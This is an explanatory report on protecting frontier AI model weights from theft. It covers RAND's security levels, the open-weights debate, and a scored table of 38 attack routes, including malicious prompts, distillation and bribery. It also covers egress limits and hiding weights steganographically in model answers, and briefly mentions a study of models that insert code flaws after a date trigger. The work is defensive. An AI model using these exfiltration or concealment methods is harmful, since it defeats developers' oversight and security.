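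The practitioner offered experience, not data, so the exchange can't show that SL5 is impossible. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 were just as pessimistic about stopping a leading state. But the other participant's goal allows for some chance of failure. If the risk is the same every year, an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing theft for two years means a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year, and a 23 to 43 percent chance over five years. Two years might be enough for a model that is dangerous because it is ahead of its rivals, but not for one that can help make a biological weapon.

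Making theft more expensive is also worthwhile, even if theft remains possible. A leading state could attack an SL3 system with one of its many standard operations. Against a sound SL4 system, it would probably need one of its few top-priority operations, which can cost up to $1 billion, and would have to give up another target. The larger operation would also involve more people over a longer time, giving the defender more chances to notice it.

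At that price, stealing a model might not be cheaper than developing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A state with enough chips and skilled researchers might do better to train its own, although one without them would still have reason to steal. This assumes that the developer has left no easier way to steal the model. A company that installs weak protections and calls them SL5 pays part of the cost without making theft much harder, and would do better with a sound SL3.

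### Climbing in steps

Some people who favor proportionate security want to reach strong protection gradually. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends this approach for AI risk in general. He thinks mature research could take decades, so companies should adopt imperfect measures early, notice what goes wrong and revise them. For security, that would mean starting with ISL3, which RAND's researchers think frontier developers can probably begin implementing now.

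Theft is hard to manage by trial and error. A company may never find out that someone has copied its weights, and if it does, improving its policy won't undo the loss. Some protections also take so long to arrange that a company can't add them quickly when it revises its policy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise organizations that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start planning these protections now. The SL5 Task Force gives similar advice for SL5.

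If companies prepare in this way, the two camps disagree mainly about when to impose the strictest rules. Waiting has some value, because the case for them could weaken. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training budgets level off while the computing a model uses to answer questions grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which better methods and chips are cutting about fourfold a year, but would still pay the much larger cost of running the model. The weights would then be less worth stealing, and an air gap would be harder to justify.

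Waiting also requires the company to recognize early when it will need SL5, because the Task Force allows up to six months for switching it on. A company has a financial reason to put off that judgment. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

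## The case for openness and against secrecy

People who debate how tightly to guard a model usually assume that its developer should keep it private. Many companies and some campaigners dispute that, at least for most models. Some want developers to publish weights and methods so that other people can use and study them. Others are less concerned with publication than with how strict secrecy affects the organizations that practice it.

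In the summer of 2026 the dispute became a public fight. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports then suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Amazon signed, and so did Google and OpenAI, which keep their most advanced models closed. Anthropic didn't sign, and on July 27 it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

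Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, followed on August 10 with a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta released a new family of open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, the same day.

These statements often mix three arguments: open models spread benefits and let outsiders do research; secrecy concentrates power in a few companies, or in the state that guards them; and employees, evaluators and the public find it harder to check a locked-down laboratory. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

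### What people gain from open weights

An organization that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, adapt it and keep its data in-house. The signatories of Microsoft's letter expect startups and universities to build on open-weight models without paying to train one from scratch. A company could use a cheap specialized model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one. The signatories also think open weights strengthen competition among AI developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications.

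Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users. When the US government forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, customers could do nothing. Willison thinks that episode gave the signatories good reason to worry about restrictions on open models.

Amodei accepts much of this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on them. He disagrees with the signatories about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack.

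The signatories argue that a broad community of outside researchers will find flaws in open models and develop safeguards. Customers of a closed model mostly see its answers, while researchers who have the weights can also study the calculations behind those answers, retrain the model to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years after the developer has withdrawn the model.

The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. When a volunteer fixes a security hole in web server software, the people running it want the fix, but someone using an open model to plan an attack doesn't want a safer version and can keep the old one. The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

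They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos gives this argument some support, but in that case defenders got the model before the public did. If a developer publishes weights, attackers and defenders get them at the same time, and the defenders still have to repair their systems.

Amodei thinks the imbalance could be much worse in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing a defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long that takes.

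Neither the signatories nor Amodei offers measurements to settle whether openness favors defenders. Amodei wants to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testing is a reasonable way to decide individual cases, but a test shows only what people can get a model to do at the time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after training are often cheap, so a small team could use them to make a published model more capable. A model that narrowly passed its tests could become dangerous later, when its developer could no longer withdraw it. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for a model that is far from dangerous than for one that barely passes.

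### Publishing some models and guarding others

Meta, the best-known American advocate of open models, has not published everything. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg promised to put very capable AI in people's hands, but he also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In 2026 the company declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August it pledged to open a version of the model.

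A company can publish some models' weights and keep others private. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta designed Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, to run on a laptop and trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, whose weights it had kept private. Meta also says its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. A company that publishes only the models that pass such a review still has to protect the others.

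The signatories of the July letter ask the government not to restrict developers who choose to publish their models. They don't ask developers to publish their best models or to relax the security around unpublished ones. They argue that closed models are not automatically safe, because thieves can steal them, but that is also a reason to protect closed models better. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still want SL4 security for a model that can help make a biological weapon.

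Critics see commercial motives in Meta's position. In *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, Bernoff writes that companies behind in a technology market always argue for open standards, which erode the leader's advantage. He places Meta well behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is a good reason not to rely on Zuckerberg's assurances, but it doesn't refute his arguments. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome of the debate over openness, because it sells access to closed models.

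### Sharing methods

The public debate has mostly been about weights, but a similar case can be made for sharing methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If developers kept all such improvements secret, each would have to rediscover what the others already knew. Universities and small companies would gain the most from publication because they have the fewest chips.

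RAND's researchers take no position on which insights developers should share, and they call the effect of sharing them widely "highly contested". For a narrow technique, people can at least consider its use. One that improves a model's medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. But many insights make models better or cheaper in general, so the same method helps a hospital, a rival company and a hostile military.

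When a general method spreads, its inventor usually loses money. It is harder to say whether society gains or loses, and RAND's researchers expect the answer could change as AI systems gain new beneficial or dangerous abilities. They say a developer would have to consider, among other things, the harm the method could enable, how likely others are to discover it independently, and how fast AI ought to advance.

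The likelihood of independent discovery is partly a factual question. If rivals will probably find a method within three months, secrecy delays them by three months at most, which may not justify much disruption to research. Disagreements about how fast AI should advance are harder to resolve. Two people who agree on every fact about an efficient training method will still disagree about whether its spread is beneficial or harmful if one wants faster progress and the other fears that AI is already advancing too quickly.

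### Concentrated power

Zuckerberg's main argument is about the concentration of power. In an interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. In essay passages reproduced by Bernoff, he predicts worse outcomes for everyone else if a few people, companies or governments hold the power of superintelligence. He wants many people and businesses to have AI agents that check and compete with one another, and several leading developers whose models have different values.

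The argument also has supporters with no stake in Meta's success. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg "downright evil on his worst" day but agreed with him about open-source AI.

Strict security could add to this concentration. Few companies can afford isolated data centers and vetted staff, so requiring SL5 might leave only a handful able to work on the most capable models. The top security levels may also need government help, such as clearances, which would give the state more influence over who does the work. An organization that fears its own government more than a foreign one might reasonably object to that.

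However, a company can keep a model's weights secret and still sell access to millions of customers. Much of Zuckerberg's own plan works this way, with Meta offering everyone free or affordable access to its tools. This spreads the benefits but does less to spread power, because the company still sets the terms and can withdraw the service. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights.

People still need enough computing power to run a published model. Almost anyone can run one small enough for a laptop, but the largest would go mainly to companies and governments with data centers. Publishing the largest models might increase the number of holders from a few to dozens or hundreds, which would be a real check on a dominant company but far short of putting the most powerful AI in everybody's hands. The checks Zuckerberg describes would also fail wherever attacking is much easier than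 defending, as Amodei fears it will be in biology.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both fear that a government could hold overwhelming AI power. Amodei worries mainly that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a state publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for its army and security services. He wants to deny China advanced chips and stop companies there from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Microsoft's letter defends distillation as a common technique and proposes targeted legal measures against its unlawful use.

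Weak security would not solve the problem of concentrated power. A state that stole a model from a poorly defended company would have no reason to share it with the public. Anyone who wants power spread more widely should therefore prefer deliberate publication to theft, and has reason to want unpublished models well protected. RAND's two highest security levels address attacks by states, but its researchers mostly had foreign governments in mind, so even SL5 might not protect a developer from its own government. People who worry about their own government need legal limits on its power and several independent developers, which no security level provides.

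### Checking a locked-down laboratory

The signatories of the July letter also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. People outside a company depend on its employees, independent evaluators and published findings to learn whether a model is dangerous. Strict security restricts access to information and requires monitoring the people who have it, so it can obstruct those who might raise an alarm.

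Suppose an employee thinks her company has ignored an alarming test result. At ISL3, she would be subject to nondisclosure agreements and monitoring software, and the company would track and watermark its documents. At ISL4, the company would also review what she publishes and set rules for her use of social media. It might plant false details in documents (a canary trap) to find out who leaked them. The measures that help the company identify a spy would identify her just as easily.

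Compartments can also make it harder for employees to recognize a problem. RAND's researchers want no single insider at ISL4 to be able to reach a complete set of the company's insights. An employee might see a test result but not the training method that explains it, or know about the method but never hear of the test. Anyone who could see everything would probably be a senior manager, who may have the least interest in reporting a problem.

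RAND's framework already includes part of a remedy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection among the measures for ISL2, and because the levels are cumulative, the protection should remain in place at ISL5. It also helps security, because an employee who can safely report a concern has less reason to take documents out of the building. But a reporting channel would achieve little if it led only to the managers the employee was complaining about. It would need to reach someone outside management who is allowed to see the secret evidence.

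Employees can sometimes warn the public without revealing secrets. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter disclosed no weights or training methods. But its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is weak evidence of how a company would treat someone who contradicted its leaders.

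Embedded evaluators could help with such disputes. These outside experts work within a company under its security rules, so they can test a model on its premises without taking a copy of the weights. The arrangement is compatible with much of RAND's framework. At ISL4, for example, the company should have independent assessors examine the security of each compartment, though they look for security weaknesses and don't judge whether the model is safe.

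At ISL5, an evaluator who has to understand how the data, training method and test results fit together would need an exception to the ban on working across compartments. Each evaluator would also be another person a spy could recruit. Still, a few carefully vetted evaluators would add little risk at a company where hundreds of employees already have sensitive access.

Advocates of open models reasonably object that a company may choose evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass it, whereas anyone with suitable computers, including the company's harshest critics, can examine a published model. Evaluators would provide a better check if the company could not choose them on its own or stop them from publishing their conclusions.

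A company can keep its weights secret and still publish its safety findings. Anthropic published its experiment on models that began inserting security holes into code when the year changed, and other researchers could learn from the result without having Anthropic's models. Some findings are harder to separate from valuable know-how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models both easier to align with people's wishes and more useful as products, so a policy of sharing safety research while withholding commercially valuable methods would have called for both sharing and withholding it. A detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could also help an attacker. In such cases a company can publish the result and withhold the details, but outsiders have to trust its account unless an independent evaluator has seen the evidence.

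## Whether model weights can be kept from a determined thief

Companies that publish some models usually keep others private, so they face the same problem of protecting weights as companies that publish none. A developer can't just lock the weights away, because a model is useful only while computers are running it.

### Where the weights are

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights. During training, thousands of chips keep changing the weights, and the developer saves a full copy at intervals in case something fails. Researchers then load the trained model to adjust it or study how it works, which can mean reading the weights directly. The company's staff also use the model in their daily work. A public service needs many complete copies running at once, because one copy can answer only so many people. Some developers also install a model on a customer's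 premises, where its security depends on the customer's computers.

Copies are also stored in less controlled places. Thiergart said in May 2025 that AI researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, although she expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centers.

A thief who steals an encrypted copy of a model's weights, whether from a disk or a cable, gets nothing useful without the key. But to produce an answer, AI chips have to multiply the weights by numbers that represent the text so far, and the known ways of calculating on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. While a model is running, its weights are therefore readable somewhere in the machine. A thief can go after them there, or after the key that unlocks the stored copies.

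### Thirty-eight routes

RAND's experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attack class, OC1 to OC5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. An operation counts as a success if the route brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The table gives RAND's scores, with simplified route names.

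| Category | Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws with a fix the company hasn't installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Known flaws without a complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | A single secret flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | A large supply of secret flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Using stolen credentials | Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
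| | Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Credentials already exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding limited access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or login methods | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Deliberate back doors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Bugs in access-control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secrets on which a protocol relies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
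| Going around the main defenses | Wrong settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Less protected copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Specific to AI | Existing flaws in AI software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Sabotaged AI components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that trigger code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Working out weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
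| | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Reaching sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Reaching devices kept elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Evading entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
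| | Defeating hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Forced entry with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppliers | Outside services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Outside code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors who hold information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| People | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
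| | Planted job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Leverage over the organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Access the organization approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Attackers can often use a software flaw that the maker has already fixed, because many companies are slow to install updates. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and so has had no days to fix. A criminal group may find one that suits its target, while a leading state can keep a supply of them. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such a supply is.

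An attacker with an employee's login may not need to exploit a security flaw. Uninstalled updates, tricked employees and exposed credentials each give even an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. An attacker who gets into an ordinary account can then look for ways to gain administrator privileges.

A thief can often steal a less protected copy of the weights, which is much easier than defeating the system that checks logins and permissions. A developer may guard the main copy well and forget an old one on a test server. RAND's experts estimated that a leading state's standard operation would have more than an 80 percent chance of exploiting a less protected copy.

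The AI-specific routes include accidental flaws in the software that trains and runs models, and planted ones, as in the PyTorch case. A malicious prompt may also cause the software around a model to run an attacker's code. An attacker can try to calculate the weights from a model's answers, or train an imitation on those answers, without breaking into a server. The experts agreed mainly that they were unsure how feasible these routes were.

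Side channels leak information through a machine's physical behavior, such as its radio emissions or response time. An air gap doesn't rule out an attack, since malware can enter on a device carried in by a person. RAND's experts gave a standard state operation a 20 to 40 percent chance of reaching an isolated network, and a top-priority one 60 to 80 percent. The remaining 15 routes run through buildings, suppliers and people. The experts thought a capable attacker in the OC3 class had a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery or extortion, so better software alone won't protect weights.

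Ten of the 38 routes score above 1 for an amateur, 15 for a professional working alone, and 29 for criminal syndicates and insiders. For a leading state's standard operation, only a military takeover scores 1. For a top-priority operation, 29 routes have a better than 60 percent chance of success. RAND's researchers write that eight routes score 1 for all three lower classes and higher for the state classes, but their table shows nine.

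A score of 1 counts as infeasible in deciding which defenses a level needs, even though it allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If five independent operations each had a 20 percent chance, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so this cutoff may be too high. The scores also assume a company with only basic security, so they help show what a developer must defend against but not how well a better system would hold.

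### Defenses from SL1 to SL5

At SL1, the first of RAND's benchmarks, a developer takes ordinary precautions. It keeps the weights inside the company, encrypts them as best it can, logs access to them and requires more than a password to log in. RAND advises using standard commercial products at this level, because a company that builds its own security tools is more likely to introduce flaws.

At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. It tracks the copies across its network, stores encryption keys in a dedicated system and hires outsiders to test its security. Much of what follows depends on gathering the copies in a few places, because a company can't restrict or watch copies it doesn't know about.

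At SL3, researchers can use a model without having a copy of it. To retrain a model on new examples at a loosely run company, a researcher would copy the weights to her own workspace. At SL3, she could send the examples to a program on a dedicated machine, which would do the training and let her test the result without giving her the weights. The program should offer only simple operations and rely on as little outside code as possible, because each extra feature is another place for a flaw. Specialists call all these places together the attack surface. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

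At SL3, more than one person should approve sensitive operations, and staff and software should watch for unusual ones. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's researchers think well-designed programs for using the weights can ease much of this conflict by letting people work with the model without being able to take it.

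RAND's researchers no longer accept software alone for the most important protections at SL4. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and it protects the logs from intruders. The company delays sensitive operations long enough for someone to review them and, where the technology allows, encrypts weights even while they are in use. It also keeps testing its defenses by trying to steal its own weights, manually and with automated tools.

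SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Engineers add noise and delays to hide a machine's signals, and they make the model take a constant time to respond so that timing reveals nothing. They check the designs of key hardware components by mathematical proof (formal verification). Lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because a thief could use any recovery method too. If something breaks on the isolated network, staff may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if the fault has stopped an important service.

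The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were independent and an attacker had an even chance of getting through each one, he would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. Real layers often share something, such as a supplier or an administrator who can switch several of them off, and eight layers controlled by one person may offer little more protection against that person than one layer would.

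### Keeping weights unreadable in use

Confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, confines the readable weights to a protected part of the hardware. The weights arrive encrypted. Before releasing the key, the developer's system requires attestation, in which the chip uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to prove its identity and show what software it is running. The chip then blocks the rest of the computer from the memory it is using, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts sensitive data again before giving up control of that memory. An intruder who has taken over the surrounding computer should find only encrypted data.

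RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 RAND's researchers considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the computer's ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas an SL5 chip should control these functions itself. Commercial suppliers also don't promise to resist physical attacks, which is a serious omission if the attacker is an intelligence service that might bribe a technician.

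An intruder might also misuse authorized code by combining several approved operations, each harmless on its own, so that together they send the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent them. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip confirms that operations run in an approved order. A developer could also approve only larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole, which wouldn't depend on the chipmaker but would be harder for the developer to implement.

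### Limiting how fast data can leave

A thief who gets past the other defenses still has to take the weights out, and their size makes this take a long time if the outgoing connection is slow. A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight needs one byte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry that file out in about 13 minutes. If a device on the only way out limited traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, the same file would take about 116 days.

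An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a network. It slows all outgoing data equally, so unlike monitoring software, it doesn't need to distinguish theft from normal work. The limit should be in hardware because an intruder who controls the network's software could raise a software limit.

A developer can use the same division to set the cap. To keep a one-terabyte model safe for five years, it has to hold outgoing data to about 6 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 1,500 tokens of text each second. That might suit a small research group, but not a public service. A service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would send out about 400 gigabytes of text daily, more than 40 times what a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows.

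In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues also assume that a protected model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and say that developers need other controls if it isn't. Developers can reduce the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out summaries instead of full results. They can also put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area, so that this traffic isn't subject to the limit on outgoing data.

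RAND's experts debated egress limits heatedly. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and wouldn't interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how much data legitimate users need, since a limit that is practical for an internal research model could cripple a popular product.

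Compression weakens the limit. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the 116 days to 58, and using a quarter of a byte would cut them to 29. The smaller copy would usually perform somewhat worse, but a thief might accept that. A developer should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest version of the model still worth stealing.

Slow theft is harder to rule out. Copying the model from one site at a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would take 116 days. An alert security team might notice an intruder in that time, but RAND's researchers write that most advanced groups stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. If a company kept the model at ten sites, each with its own limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a thief inside all of them could copy a different tenth from each and finish in less than 12 days.

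The SL5 draft uses encrypted drives for larger transfers. These drives are another way weights could leave, so protection also depends on the people who handle the drives and hold the keys.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the server running a model could hide the weights in the model's replies, a form of steganography. A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, and the intruder's software could choose between two of them to represent a 0 or a 1. The replies would look normal to customers, but someone who knew the code could recover the hidden data.

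Stealing a one-terabyte model at one bit per token would take 8 trillion tokens. A service producing 100 billion tokens a day would generate them in 80 days, but a thief posing as a customer would have to buy them. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the top of RAND's estimate for the cost of running a model, they would cost $40 million. This is four times the maximum budget RAND gives for a standard state operation, but well within the budget for a top-priority one. A thief who could also read other customers' answers might pay much less.

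An egress limit reduces the amount of text available for hiding data, but it doesn't show whether an answer has weights hidden in it. Rinberg and co-authors addressed this problem in a 2025 paper on verifying inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers. In this kind of verification, a trusted computer repeats the calculation and checks that the model would have produced the recorded answer. Language models choose many of their words partly at random, so the checker also needs a record of the random numbers. Once those numbers are fixed, an honest server's output can vary very little.

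The match won't always be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently and occasionally produce a different word. A checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief could hide data among them. Verification can still make theft much slower. If it reduced the hidden data from one bit per token to one bit per hundred tokens, the 80 days in the example would become 8,000, or about 22 years. The developer must also protect the computer that does the checking, because it also needs access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to monitor for steganography but don't prescribe a method.

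### The draft SL5 standard

The standard combines many of these protections in a single design. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for American federal information systems. For each control they selected, they reprint NIST's requirement, fill in some of the details that NIST leaves to each organization, and explain how the control applies to AI.

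The catalogue was chosen because high-security organizations already use it and can easily see what is new. The web version lists 43 controls in 10 families, with 22 in families that deal mainly with access, networks and computing and 21 in families that deal with buildings, staff, purchasing and suppliers. Most of the remaining controls an SL5 system needs would come from existing government standards.

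The design has one protected area inside another. The larger area is an isolated network for developing, training and using models within the company. It can include several buildings, even an office in a distant city, as long as each meets the physical requirements. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

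This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, since all code must be tested and signed first. Researchers outside the enclave can use the model through controlled connections and experiment more freely on the wider network. AI systems that write and run their own experiments also work on the wider network, in confined environments with few privileges. At least two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and the AI chips encrypt the data they send one another.

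An isolated network still needs outside information, including training data and software. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools look for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, but they include the requirement anyway and call for research.

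Governments and companies have long used several parts of the design, including isolated networks, approved lists of software, network encryption devices and two-person approval. Chips that encrypt data in use are on the market, but they don't yet meet the draft's requirements. Preventing composition attacks and reliably detecting malicious data are still research problems. The draft specifies a physical cap on outgoing data but not a number, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

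The network in the draft has no part that the public can reach, so the draft doesn't settle how to run a commercial service at SL5. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could go on answering requests at all at that level. In 2024, RAND's researchers suggested that someone develop an AI version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks use to do calculations with a secret key without revealing it. The AI version would take in a question and return an answer, and the weights would never leave the device in readable form.

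### What the evidence supports at each level

SL1 and SL2 have the strongest support because their measures address attacks that happen constantly. RAND observed in its 2026 study of know-how that the lower levels' measures closely match industry best practice, which most frontier developers might already follow. One determined employee could still defeat a company's SL2 defenses.

SL3 is also a realistic goal, since its main measures are familiar from other industries. Letting people use the weights only through programs that don't copy them should block many of the simplest insider thefts. There is less evidence about how well the combined measures work against a skilled insider who understands the programs and can look for flaws in them.

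At SL4, the case that weights can be protected rests more on reasoning than on experience. A working egress limit will delay any attacker, provided the developer has blocked other ways of taking the weights out. Confidential computing could make a large difference, but its protection is incomplete while chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Other well-defended organizations have a discouraging record. RAND's researchers point to severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, and they conclude that the security required of American critical infrastructure doesn't consistently keep out foreign states.

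Nobody has yet shown that a company can reach SL5. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. He proposes starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. RAND's data-center design of August 2026 makes such sites look more achievable, but nobody will know how well a working site holds up until attackers have tested it. A model has the best chance against a leading state if it stays on an isolated network and produces little output. One that serves millions of customers over the internet remains much harder to protect.

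## Insiders, buildings and suppliers

A developer that keeps its best model on an isolated network must still give some people access, house the machines in a building and buy them from suppliers. An attacker can use any of these to get around the network's defenses, and much of the work of preventing this falls to personnel managers, architects and purchasing departments.

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, so its SL3 benchmark includes every measure needed against either threat. Limits on what employees can do with the weights also restrict a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop, because his requests to the company's servers look the same as the employee's. RAND's researchers consider insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

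### How outsiders recruit insiders

A spy can recruit employees without openly asking them to betray the company, a request that many would refuse and some would report. RAND's researchers write that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and pick a story that suits the employee's beliefs. If an employee thinks the company is too secretive, the recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter can propose a scheme that supposedly slows it down. Some employees never realize that they have done anything wrong. For example, a stranger might pay one of them to try out a new product that gives the attacker a way into the company's systems.

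Recruiters often make contact at a conference, online, or through a business offer, an academic offer or a romance. Either money or conviction can motivate someone to spy. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, objected to US policy toward Central America. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it only for the money, though people who knew him suspected other motives.

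A recruiter can also gain leverage over an employee by asking for something minor, such as a copy of one file, and then threatening to expose her unless she does more. Threats of violence take even less preparation, since an ordinary criminal can find out where a person lives. States can also threaten an employee's relatives. Ukrainian intelligence officers have reportedly faced Russian threats to kill their families unless they spied for Russia.

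A patient state can train its own agents and help them get hired at an AI company. This costs more than bribing an existing employee, but the same training can qualify an agent for jobs at many employers, so the state may train one long before it chooses a target. RAND's experts thought a leading state could readily do this but criminal groups could not.

An organization as a whole can also come under pressure. An investor whose money looks harmless might gain influence over a company, then promote a partnership that requires the company to install a partner's software. RAND's benchmark for SL4 therefore includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence. Executives may also knowingly grant access, and staff below them may never find out.

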